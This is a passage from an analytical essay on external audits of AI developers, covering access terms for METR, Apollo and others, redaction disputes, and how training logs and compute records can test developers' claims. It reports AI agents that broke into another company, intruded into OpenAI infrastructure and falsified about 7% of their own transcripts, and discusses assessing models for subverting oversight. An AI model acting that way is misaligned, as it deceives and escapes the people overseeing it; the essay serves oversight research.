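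The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

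The investigators also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, calling the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The investigators could learn very little about the other 79 because their investigation was confined to one incident and eighteen days.

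The original plan was for two days on site. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity.

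The extra time also let the investigators correct a misreading. Until the third visit, they thought a word that recurred in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was an agent's name, usually for an agent that was organising much of the work. Outsiders reading a training log would probably make similar mistakes. OpenAI invited the investigators back both times, but a less willing developer could have ended their access after two days.

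The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they asked for datasets and OpenAI staff fetched them. The copy of the message store held about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that followed the agents' own convention for marking messages, and checked the rest together with an OpenAI researcher. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times instead and tested its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth.

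OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the model to see whether it would repeat the behaviour.

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of redaction. A developer can therefore give an auditor false records in good faith, so auditors also need technical checks for altered records.

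METR could publish a description of the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

To address the redactions, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR had done the same in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers who trust METR can tell from such statements whether the redactions matter.

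METR writes that it was conscious of possibly discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, an auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about displeasing the developer.

### Near-employee access at Anthropic

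Anthropic made METR an embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

METR's assessors can browse, and may come across records they didn't know existed, whereas the European Commission and the investigators at OpenAI have to know in advance which records to ask for. But METR can see only what the teams it is matched with can see. A risk assessment team presumably works with test results and transcripts, and may have no use for cloud bills or scheduler logs. Reuters doesn't mention compute records.

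Accounts differ on whether some categories of information are closed to METR or can be redacted from what it publishes, a difference that matters for training logs. According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published the same day, instead lists these as material Anthropic can redact from METR's publications, and includes only "certain model architecture details". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also describes them as redactions.

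The public loses little if METR may read about the architecture but not publish it. If METR can't read about it, however, the restriction could close off part of the training log, because a run's settings normally include the model's size and shape. An auditor would need those settings to check a developer's FLOP total against them. An access clause should therefore list what the auditor may not see separately from what the auditor may not publish.

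Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

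Other assessors get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

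An assessor hoping for promotion has an incentive to be agreeable, and generous access doesn't change that, because Anthropic decides who moves up.

### OpenAI's November agreements

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November come closest to giving outsiders training logs. OpenAI selected its largest reinforcement learning run to date for METR to examine. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. METR can sample checkpoints and rollouts from that run and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

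Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI is to provide selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of staff interventions during training. The intervention records are particularly useful because nobody can tell from a finished model who changed its training or why.

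The other two agreements have less to do with auditing. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the internal workings of neural networks and will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi says, this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

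Apollo's publication terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

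This attestation rule is defensible, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened. But outsiders also learn from staff about problems the company hasn't mentioned, and the rule lets the company decide whether to confirm them. If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody restarted a run after a worrying test result, and Apollo has access to the training log and can find the restart there, it doesn't need OpenAI's attestation. Anthropic has taken a more relaxed approach and, according to UA.News, encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

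Critics object mainly that OpenAI promised more. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Three former OpenAI safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report see the November terms as a retreat from that pledge and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given Altman's commitment.

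The blog thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired the three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, so they are not neutral observers. Justified or not, the firings could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor. The blog itself complains that the assessors have no access to Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can speak to, and that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the METR scope extremely narrow but considers the agreements a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

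OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It argues that access should depend on what each evaluation needs, and that some investigations require sustained on-site work while others can rely on deployed models or public documents. It says norms for embedded assessments are not yet standardised, and calls these agreements a first phase. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord.

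The scopes are a reasonable way to divide the work. METR will probably learn more from one training run, with access to its checkpoints and rollouts, than from a tour of the whole company. But OpenAI selected the run, and an auditor can't find problems in runs it doesn't know about. To learn about those runs, it would need a list of everything that ran on OpenAI's chips, which the announced terms don't include.

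### Getting back in after the engagement ends

None of the published terms that Reuters, ITPro and thezvi report lets an assessor return to the records after the engagement ends, though the underlying contracts may contain other terms. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment by METR. Both would be new engagements and would not give the assessor a standing right to reopen the earlier one.

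Suppose Apollo finishes in March 2027 and reports that training did not reward subversion. A year later, one of the models it assessed causes an incident that suggests otherwise. Apollo would want to reread the intervention records to find out what it had missed. On the reported terms, it would need permission from OpenAI, which might be facing lawsuits by then and might not have kept the records. A buyer under the UK government's model contract would still have its audit right at that point.

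The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on secure access to AI models in a project supported by Google. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists "access persistence" among the main security risks. This occurs when an account or connection stays active after the authorised period and an attacker can exploit it. The report recommends passwords and keys that expire automatically, checks for dormant accounts, and contract terms that end access on a fixed date and require the assessor to destroy its data.

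These precautions are compatible with a survival period, because the developer can close every account on the last day while the auditor keeps a right to request a new, temporary one for a stated purpose. Destroying the auditor's data is harder to reconcile with later checks, because the auditor must then rely on the developer's copies and can't tell whether they match the records it first saw. The auditor should at least keep its working notes and a way to recognise the originals, such as a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code computed from a record that later shows whether the record has changed.

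There is also a scientific argument for continued access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers can repeat an evaluation only if they can still use the same model after newer versions have replaced it. Similarly, other auditors can check an audit of a training run only if they can see the logs.

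### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and someone soon posted it on a public file-sharing network. Attackers also target assessors. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later, in a second incident, had probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a firm that audits several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, because its staff remember what they have seen.

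The security risks depend on the type of access. Hurel and colleagues rate seven types as low, medium or high against a list of risks, and stress that the ratings are only indicative. They rate access to training data and methods as a high risk for helping a rival reproduce a model, because these amount to a blueprint. They rate access to computing infrastructure as low for that risk, but high for stolen credentials and for lingering access, which is especially hard to detect and revoke there.

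This suggests handling training logs and compute records differently. A competitor would learn relatively little from a table of which jobs ran on which chips, so the developer can export it, and the auditor never has to log in to the cluster that produced it. A detailed training log comes closer to showing how to build the model, so it needs tighter handling. Auditing either kind of past record doesn't require changing anything on the developer's systems, so it avoids the riskiest kind of access in the ratings, which is permission to alter a model's internals.

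**On-site reading rooms** suit the most sensitive logs. The developer loads the records onto a computer from which nobody can copy files, the auditor reads them there, and the two sides agree on what notes may leave the room. Charnock and colleagues observe that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened. In a for-cause audit, those visitor logs would show the developer which files the auditor is worried about. If someone other than the developer held them until the audit was over, a reading room could offer the same secrecy that the UK model contract gives a buyer that suspects fraud.

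**Remote queries** let the auditor query records without seeing them. For example, the auditor might ask for the total chip-hours of all jobs that used more than 1,000 chips in March. The developer's system runs the query on the full scheduler log and returns one number, without revealing project names. To prevent the developer from inventing the number, the query can run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that an answer is correct without revealing anything else about the data.

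Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient for large computations before developers can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Adding up chip-hours takes far less computation than running a large model, so compute records are a promising place to start.

Remote queries have two further limits. If a log has been doctored, a query gives a wrong answer even when the enclave works perfectly. Auditors also have to know what to ask. The investigators at OpenAI learned how the agents had organised themselves by reading their messages, and it's hard to see which query would have led them to look. Queries also carry a risk for the developer, because a long series of narrow questions can reveal a secret that no single answer would. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing the pattern of an assessor's queries. They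 also suggest differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to answers so that they don't expose individual entries. This does no harm to a monthly total, but it makes it harder to tell whether one particular run crossed a legal threshold.

**Tiered clearance** means fewer people see more sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels based on how much of the model assessors can inspect and how much information they receive. At AL1, assessors can query the model and receive minimal information. At AL2, they see some of its internals and receive substantial information. At AL3, they have full access to the model and receive comprehensive information. The paper treats the length of access separately, with a range from less than a week before a release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with one Anthropic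 model in 2025.

The three levels are for people who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so they only partly suit an audit of records. Hurel and colleagues put descriptive data about training at AL2, and full training data and detailed hardware specifications at AL3. An auditor checking a compute total might need very detailed hardware records but no access to the model. Setting a level for each type of record would make more sense than setting one for the whole audit.

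The auditor can also limit which of its own staff see confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

**Narrow redaction categories** apply to what the auditor publishes. Anthropic's list of customer data, privileged material and architecture is easier to police than the right OpenAI had in August to remove any non-public information, because an outsider can ask whether a deleted passage belongs on the list. Apollo's terms usefully add that an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for deletion, but "confidential information" is still a very wide category.

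Someone also has to check that the developer is applying the categories honestly. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This is a real check, but it covers only what the developer wrote down and then redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a different Anthropic report, which relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

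**A neutral referee** would settle disputes over redactions, but none of the 2026 engagements appears to have one. Under the Anthropic arrangement, METR can announce that it disagrees with a redaction but can't reveal the text, so the public has to choose whom to believe. A referee acceptable to both sides could read the disputed passage in private, decide whether it falls within an agreed category, and publish the decision without revealing the passage. Judges do much the same when they privately review a document that one party claims is privileged. The referee would need technical knowledge and a deadline, since a ruling a year after the model's release would be of little use. The same person could decide whether a record the developer wants to withhold is relevant to the audit, which is likely to be the more common dispute.

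### Whether data and computing power can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors without deep access to a model could compensate with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors of other models. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

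In the first of three tasks, the probe estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this task. Access to more of a model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. This is unsurprising, since anyone who collects enough of a model's outputs can measure its fairness gap.

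The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input. The score was the probability that the probe would rank a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how much data or computing power they had. The score rose by 0.08 on average when the probe was also given the raw number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the model's last internal layer, and by 0.05 with its first. The middle layer added almost nothing.

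The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With one layer and all 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

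With full access and the most data, probes scored an average of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types. More data sometimes made the probes worse, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor whose method works well on known cases could therefore be overconfident about a new one.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a bundle of access, data and computing power for each type of audit. That seems sensible, but they did not test access to logs, which they mention only as a possible extension. I doubt that the trade-offs would carry over to logs. An auditor could send a finished model another million queries without learning how many chips trained it or whether somebody restarted the run in May. To find out what a developer did, an auditor probably needs the records. The cheating task supports this,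 because extra data did not help an auditor who could see only what the developer chose to report.

Computing power does matter once the auditor has the records. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators had to use AI agents to read them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days, and OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the work. The agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data, which the investigators didn't notice for some time.

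The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied about the transcripts, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A contract that gives an auditor access to very large logs should also provide the computing power to analyse them, and let the auditor use a model the developer didn't make.

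## What training logs and compute records contain and what they can show

Compute records could provide the list of runs that OpenAI's announced agreements leave out, and training logs could show what happened during each run on that list. A large run leaves records at every stage, from when the developer reserves the chips to when it releases the model.

| Stage | Record | Claim it can test | What it cannot show |
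|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving chips | Cloud bills and contracts | The most chip-hours the developer could have used there | What the chips computed |
| Running jobs | Scheduler entries | Which account used how many chips, and when | Whether a job's name describes it honestly |
| Running jobs | Chip telemetry and power data | Whether the chips were busy | Which model they were working on |
| Setting up the run | Configuration files and data manifests | The model's size and intended data | Whether the run followed the plan |
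| Pretraining | Loss curves, restarts and checkpoints | How much data the model processed, and which attempts led to the final model | Why somebody changed the run |
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts and rewards | What behaviour training rewarded | How the model behaves on other tasks |
| Testing and release | Evaluation results, intervention notes and approvals | Whether a safety test came before a decision | Whether the test influenced the decision |

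A few developers publish most of their training logs, so there are real examples of nearly all of these.

### From reserved chips to a finished run

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model with 32 billion parameters. The institute dedicated 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to the project for about 56 days, or 1.38 million chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the cloud bill would be about $2.75 million. The main part of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took only about 0.98 million chip-hours, and the bill wouldn't show how the other 0.4 million or so were used.

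The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, keeps more detailed records. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The team used Slurm, a common scheduler, on a cluster it shared with other projects. It submitted its training jobs under dedicated accounts, so an auditor could add up the hours for those jobs separately from the other projects' hours. But staff choose the accounts and job names, so a job named "evaluation" could be training a model.

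Power data can separate busy chips from idle ones. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the power draw of the chips used to train Olmo 3, measured several times a second. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated text drew about 600 watts, while those that spent most of their time waiting for it drew 130 to 220 watts. But generating text for training is the same work as answering customers, so power draw alone can't distinguish the two. Network traffic might help more, because the chips in a large training run exchange updates after every step, whereas copies of a model that serve customers can mostly work independently.

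The configuration file gives the model's size and settings, and the data manifest lists the training data. *OLMo* (2024), on the Allen Institute's first open model, describes tools that show which data was used at each training step. An auditor could use such a tool to check whether a developer had trained on particular private documents or test questions.

A training run can use different data from what its manifest lists. Marin, an open AI lab, discovered that one of its training runs had included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Staff had already corrected the preprocessing code to leave out the file with the questions, but the run used an older copy of the data that remained on the cluster. An auditor therefore needs a record of the files that the run loaded.

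Loss curves sometimes reveal data problems that nobody recorded. Late in the same attempt, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text didn't change. The mix of data was the same, but Marin's shuffling method had grouped similar documents together. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 regular dips in the loss during each phase of training, which the developers traced to duplicates at roughly the same position in each of 16 portions of the data. A curve gives an auditor a specific training step to ask about, though it can't identify the documents involved.

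The log of a long run also contains many false starts. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. The team treats automatic restarts as routine and distinguishes them from interventions, which it defines as deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. While pretraining its largest model, the team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before going back to an earlier one.

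Only one path through all these branches leads to the released model. *K2-V2* (2025) reconstructs that path for the team's previous model by linking the chain of checkpoints, and an auditor could do the same. A step count that resets or jumps back can have an innocent explanation. The K2 Team restarted its counter when it changed the data mix. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the first run of a 120-billion-parameter model reached step 3,009, but the second began from step 2,909 because a save error had corrupted the last checkpoint.

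Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model shows how much a final configuration file can leave out. Staff tightened a limit on the size of updates at about step 56,400 and added a filter at about step 72,200, then accidentally switched it off for several thousand steps. At step 80,000 they replaced the model's architecture and continued training from the existing parameters. An auditor who read only the last configuration would wrongly conclude that the whole run had used the second architecture.

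A developer's later account can help explain why it made changes, but it is weaker evidence than the original log. Marin, for example, wrote its report on an earlier model after the run and warns that the report may contain minor inaccuracies.

### Dating a capability or a safety test

Pretraining logs contain little information about what a model learned to do with its knowledge. To find that out, an auditor needs the rollouts from reinforcement learning and the rewards they received. If a developer claims that it never rewarded a model for evading oversight, the auditor can look for rollouts in which the model evaded oversight and check their rewards. The search covers only the tasks the developer used and the rollouts it kept.

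The log also has to identify every model that was merged into the final one. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model, for tasks such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged their parameters in a few minutes. The merge would barely show up in compute records, even though it produced a new model.

Suppose a developer says it first learned in June that its model could help someone build a weapon. An evaluation result from March showing this ability would contradict the claim, if the date is reliable. If there is no such result, the auditor can test a saved checkpoint from March. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used roughly this method to find the order in which skills appear, with about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. A positive result from the March checkpoint would show that the model had the ability then,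 but not that anyone at the company knew.

A poor evaluation result doesn't prove that a model lacked the ability being tested. The Marin model that had trained on GSM8K questions scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model in one question format but did much better in another. An auditor trying to determine when a model gained a capability should therefore check the question format the developer used as well as the score.

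To check whether a safety test came before the decision to release a model, an auditor needs dated records of both the test result and the decision. A training log may contain the test result but rarely contains the decision. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to a discussion page, a log and a conclusion. For example, one conclusion was that a stabilising setting "seems not harmful" and that Marin would use it. If a developer recorded its release decisions in the same way, an auditor could confirm the order of events, though someone may still have made up their mind before the test finished.

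### Two ways to estimate training compute

Several laws set thresholds based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has extra safety duties unless it rebuts the presumption. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶. An auditor can estimate the computation used from details of the model or of the chips that trained it, and comparing the two estimates is a good way to find errors.

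The estimate from the model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

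6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The configuration file gives the parameter count (N), and the training log gives the number of training tokens (D). This model's training compute is well above the EU threshold and well below the American one, so a 20% error in either number would make no legal difference.

The estimate from the hardware is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

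Peak speed is the most computation a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of it that goes into useful training work. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, or about 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Dividing 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by that rate gives 9 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours.

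Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta achieved 38 to 43% on its Llama 3.1 models, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats 40% as typical for models that use every parameter on every token. Other projects had much lower utilisation. The *Mecellem Models* runs reached about 19 to 21%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for periods when pretraining ran smoothly, and an average of 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts.

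Olmo 3 has enough published data to try both methods. The model has 32 billion parameters and processed 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining, so the first formula gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% utilisation, and with 0.98 million chip-hours the second formula gives 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 35% more.

Crashes and other delays account for most of this difference. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the run should have taken about 0.78 million chip-hours. The actual figure includes the delays, but the 41% leaves them out. Averaged over all the hours, utilisation was about 30%. Morrison and colleagues put the same model's pretraining at about 1.05 million chip-hours, 7% more than the published durations give, so the auditor and the developer also need to agree on when a run starts and ends.

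### The missing 15 million chip-hours

Now suppose the scheduler shows 40 million chip-hours for the 400-billion-parameter model, when the calculation predicted 25 million. The extra 15 million chip-hours, equivalent to 10,000 chips running for about nine weeks, could provide about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That would be enough to train a second, undisclosed model above the EU threshold.

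There are several innocent explanations, and a different record would settle each one.

| Explanation | Record that would settle it | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utilisation | Timestamps and tokens per second in the training log | An average of about 25% over the whole run |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Restart logs and the chain of checkpoints | Branches that don't lead to the released model |
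| Experiments | Scheduler entries matched to configuration files | Many smaller jobs with different settings |
| Inference, meaning use of a finished model | Serving logs and customer usage bills | Enough generated text to account for the hours |
| Chips reserved but idle | Chip telemetry and power data | Low power draw during those hours |

Lower utilisation could explain the whole gap, because 40 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation also come to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also explain only part of the gap. At the 30% that Olmo 3 averaged, the run would need 33 million chip-hours. Abandoned attempts could account for most of the rest. Marin's used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 17% of the 6.4 trillion that went into its final model. If this developer's abandoned attempts added the same proportion, the total would be 39 million chip-hours, leaving about 1 million of the 40 million unexplained.

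A developer that wanted to hide a second model could claim the same inefficiencies. An auditor with the training log can easily check this, because slow training lengthens the time between steps and an abandoned attempt should have its own loss curve. If the log shows a steady 40% and no large failures, it rules out both explanations.

Experiments are harder because they can use a great deal of compute. Morrison and colleagues found that development, including experiments and failed runs, took 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to build the Olmo 3 models. They also cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu that final training runs account for only 10 to 23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies.

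The auditor therefore needs to know what the 40 million chip-hours cover. If they cover only the jobs submitted under this model's account, the developer should explain the 15 million extra hours. If they cover everything the developer ran that year, 15 million extra is surprisingly little, and the auditor should ask whether some records are missing. In a company that used 100 million chip-hours for experiments, a hidden run of 15 million would not stand out in the total.

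A final training run might stand out in the list of jobs because most experiments are much smaller. An auditor could start with jobs that used thousands of chips at once and ask for the configuration file and final checkpoint of each. A developer could split a long run into short jobs, but each job after the first would have to load the checkpoint that the previous one saved. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors should see.

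If the 15 million hours went into training the same model, its total would rise to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still between the two thresholds. The developer would have misreported its compute, but its legal position would hardly change. Training a separate model would be more serious because the developer would have additional EU duties for that model once it was put on the market.

### Where the formula fails

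**Mixture-of-experts models** use only some of their parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. The K2 Team's largest model has about 376 billion parameters, excluding those that convert text into numbers and back, but uses only 23.6 billion of them per token. It processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, so the formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters would wrongly give 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it.

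An auditor who knew only the advertised size of a model could therefore be wrong by a factor of 16. For Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which has a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion at a time, the factor would be about 29. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time can also have lower utilisation, as Marin found in its comparison, so the estimate from the hardware needs adjusting too.

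**Reinforcement learning** adds computation that the number of training tokens doesn't capture. The model must generate rollouts, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and the developer may discard many of them. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training stages specific to that model.

The hardware estimate can also be too high. The chips that updated the Olmo 3 model spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts, so assuming 40% utilisation would overstate the computation they performed. *EngGPT2* (2026) sensibly calculates compute for each phase separately. Its post-training took 4,000 chip-hours and used 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 40% as much per chip-hour as the project's average. An auditor could use the same method, but would need a count of all the tokens the model generated,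 including those in discarded rollouts.

**Synthetic data**, meaning training text that another model wrote, moves part of the compute to a different job. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens were synthetic. Generating them with a model of 100 billion active parameters, an illustrative size, would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as pretraining the team's largest model.

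Under a recital of the EU AI Act, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's total, so a developer that reported only 6 × N × D could understate that total. The auditor would have to find the data generation jobs, which may have run months earlier. For Olmo 3, they ran on a different supercomputer with a different make of chip. These jobs took 4.9 million chip-hours, which Morrison and colleagues report separately because hours on the two chips are not comparable.

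**Distillation** trains a model to imitate the outputs of one or more other models, often larger ones. The K2 Team used it to refine its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The formula gives about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP for that model's pretraining, which excludes the compute used to train the models it learned from. Compute thresholds have the same limit, since a model trained with little compute may inherit abilities that took far more compute to produce. The data manifest should show where the outputs came from. If they came from another company's model, the auditor cannot access that company's training records.

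**Splitting training across sites** doesn't change the formula, but it makes the hardware estimate easy to get wrong. If the developer divided the example run equally among four data centres, the records at each one would show 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. An auditor would need to add them up, and a single cloud company couldn't do so from its own bills. Developers also move runs for ordinary reasons. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how Marin began on spare chips that Google could take back at any time, then moved to dedicated chips of an older type when those became scarce. The checkpoints and step count link the parts of such a run, so the auditor should start from the training log and ask for the compute records of every site in it.

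### What leading developers disclose

Outsiders can't do most of these calculations for leading closed models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they publish. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, found no disclosure of the amount of training data or computation, the type or number of chips, the training time, the energy used or the company that supplied the computing power. OpenAI described its data only in general terms, as public information and material from partners, users and human trainers.

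Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, on Claude 4, has much the same gaps. Anthropic described its data sources in somewhat more detail and said that the public web data ran up to March 2025. It withheld the amount of computation, details of the chips and the size of the dataset as proprietary. It named Google and Amazon as cloud partners, so an auditor would know which companies to ask for bills, but it kept the division between them confidential.

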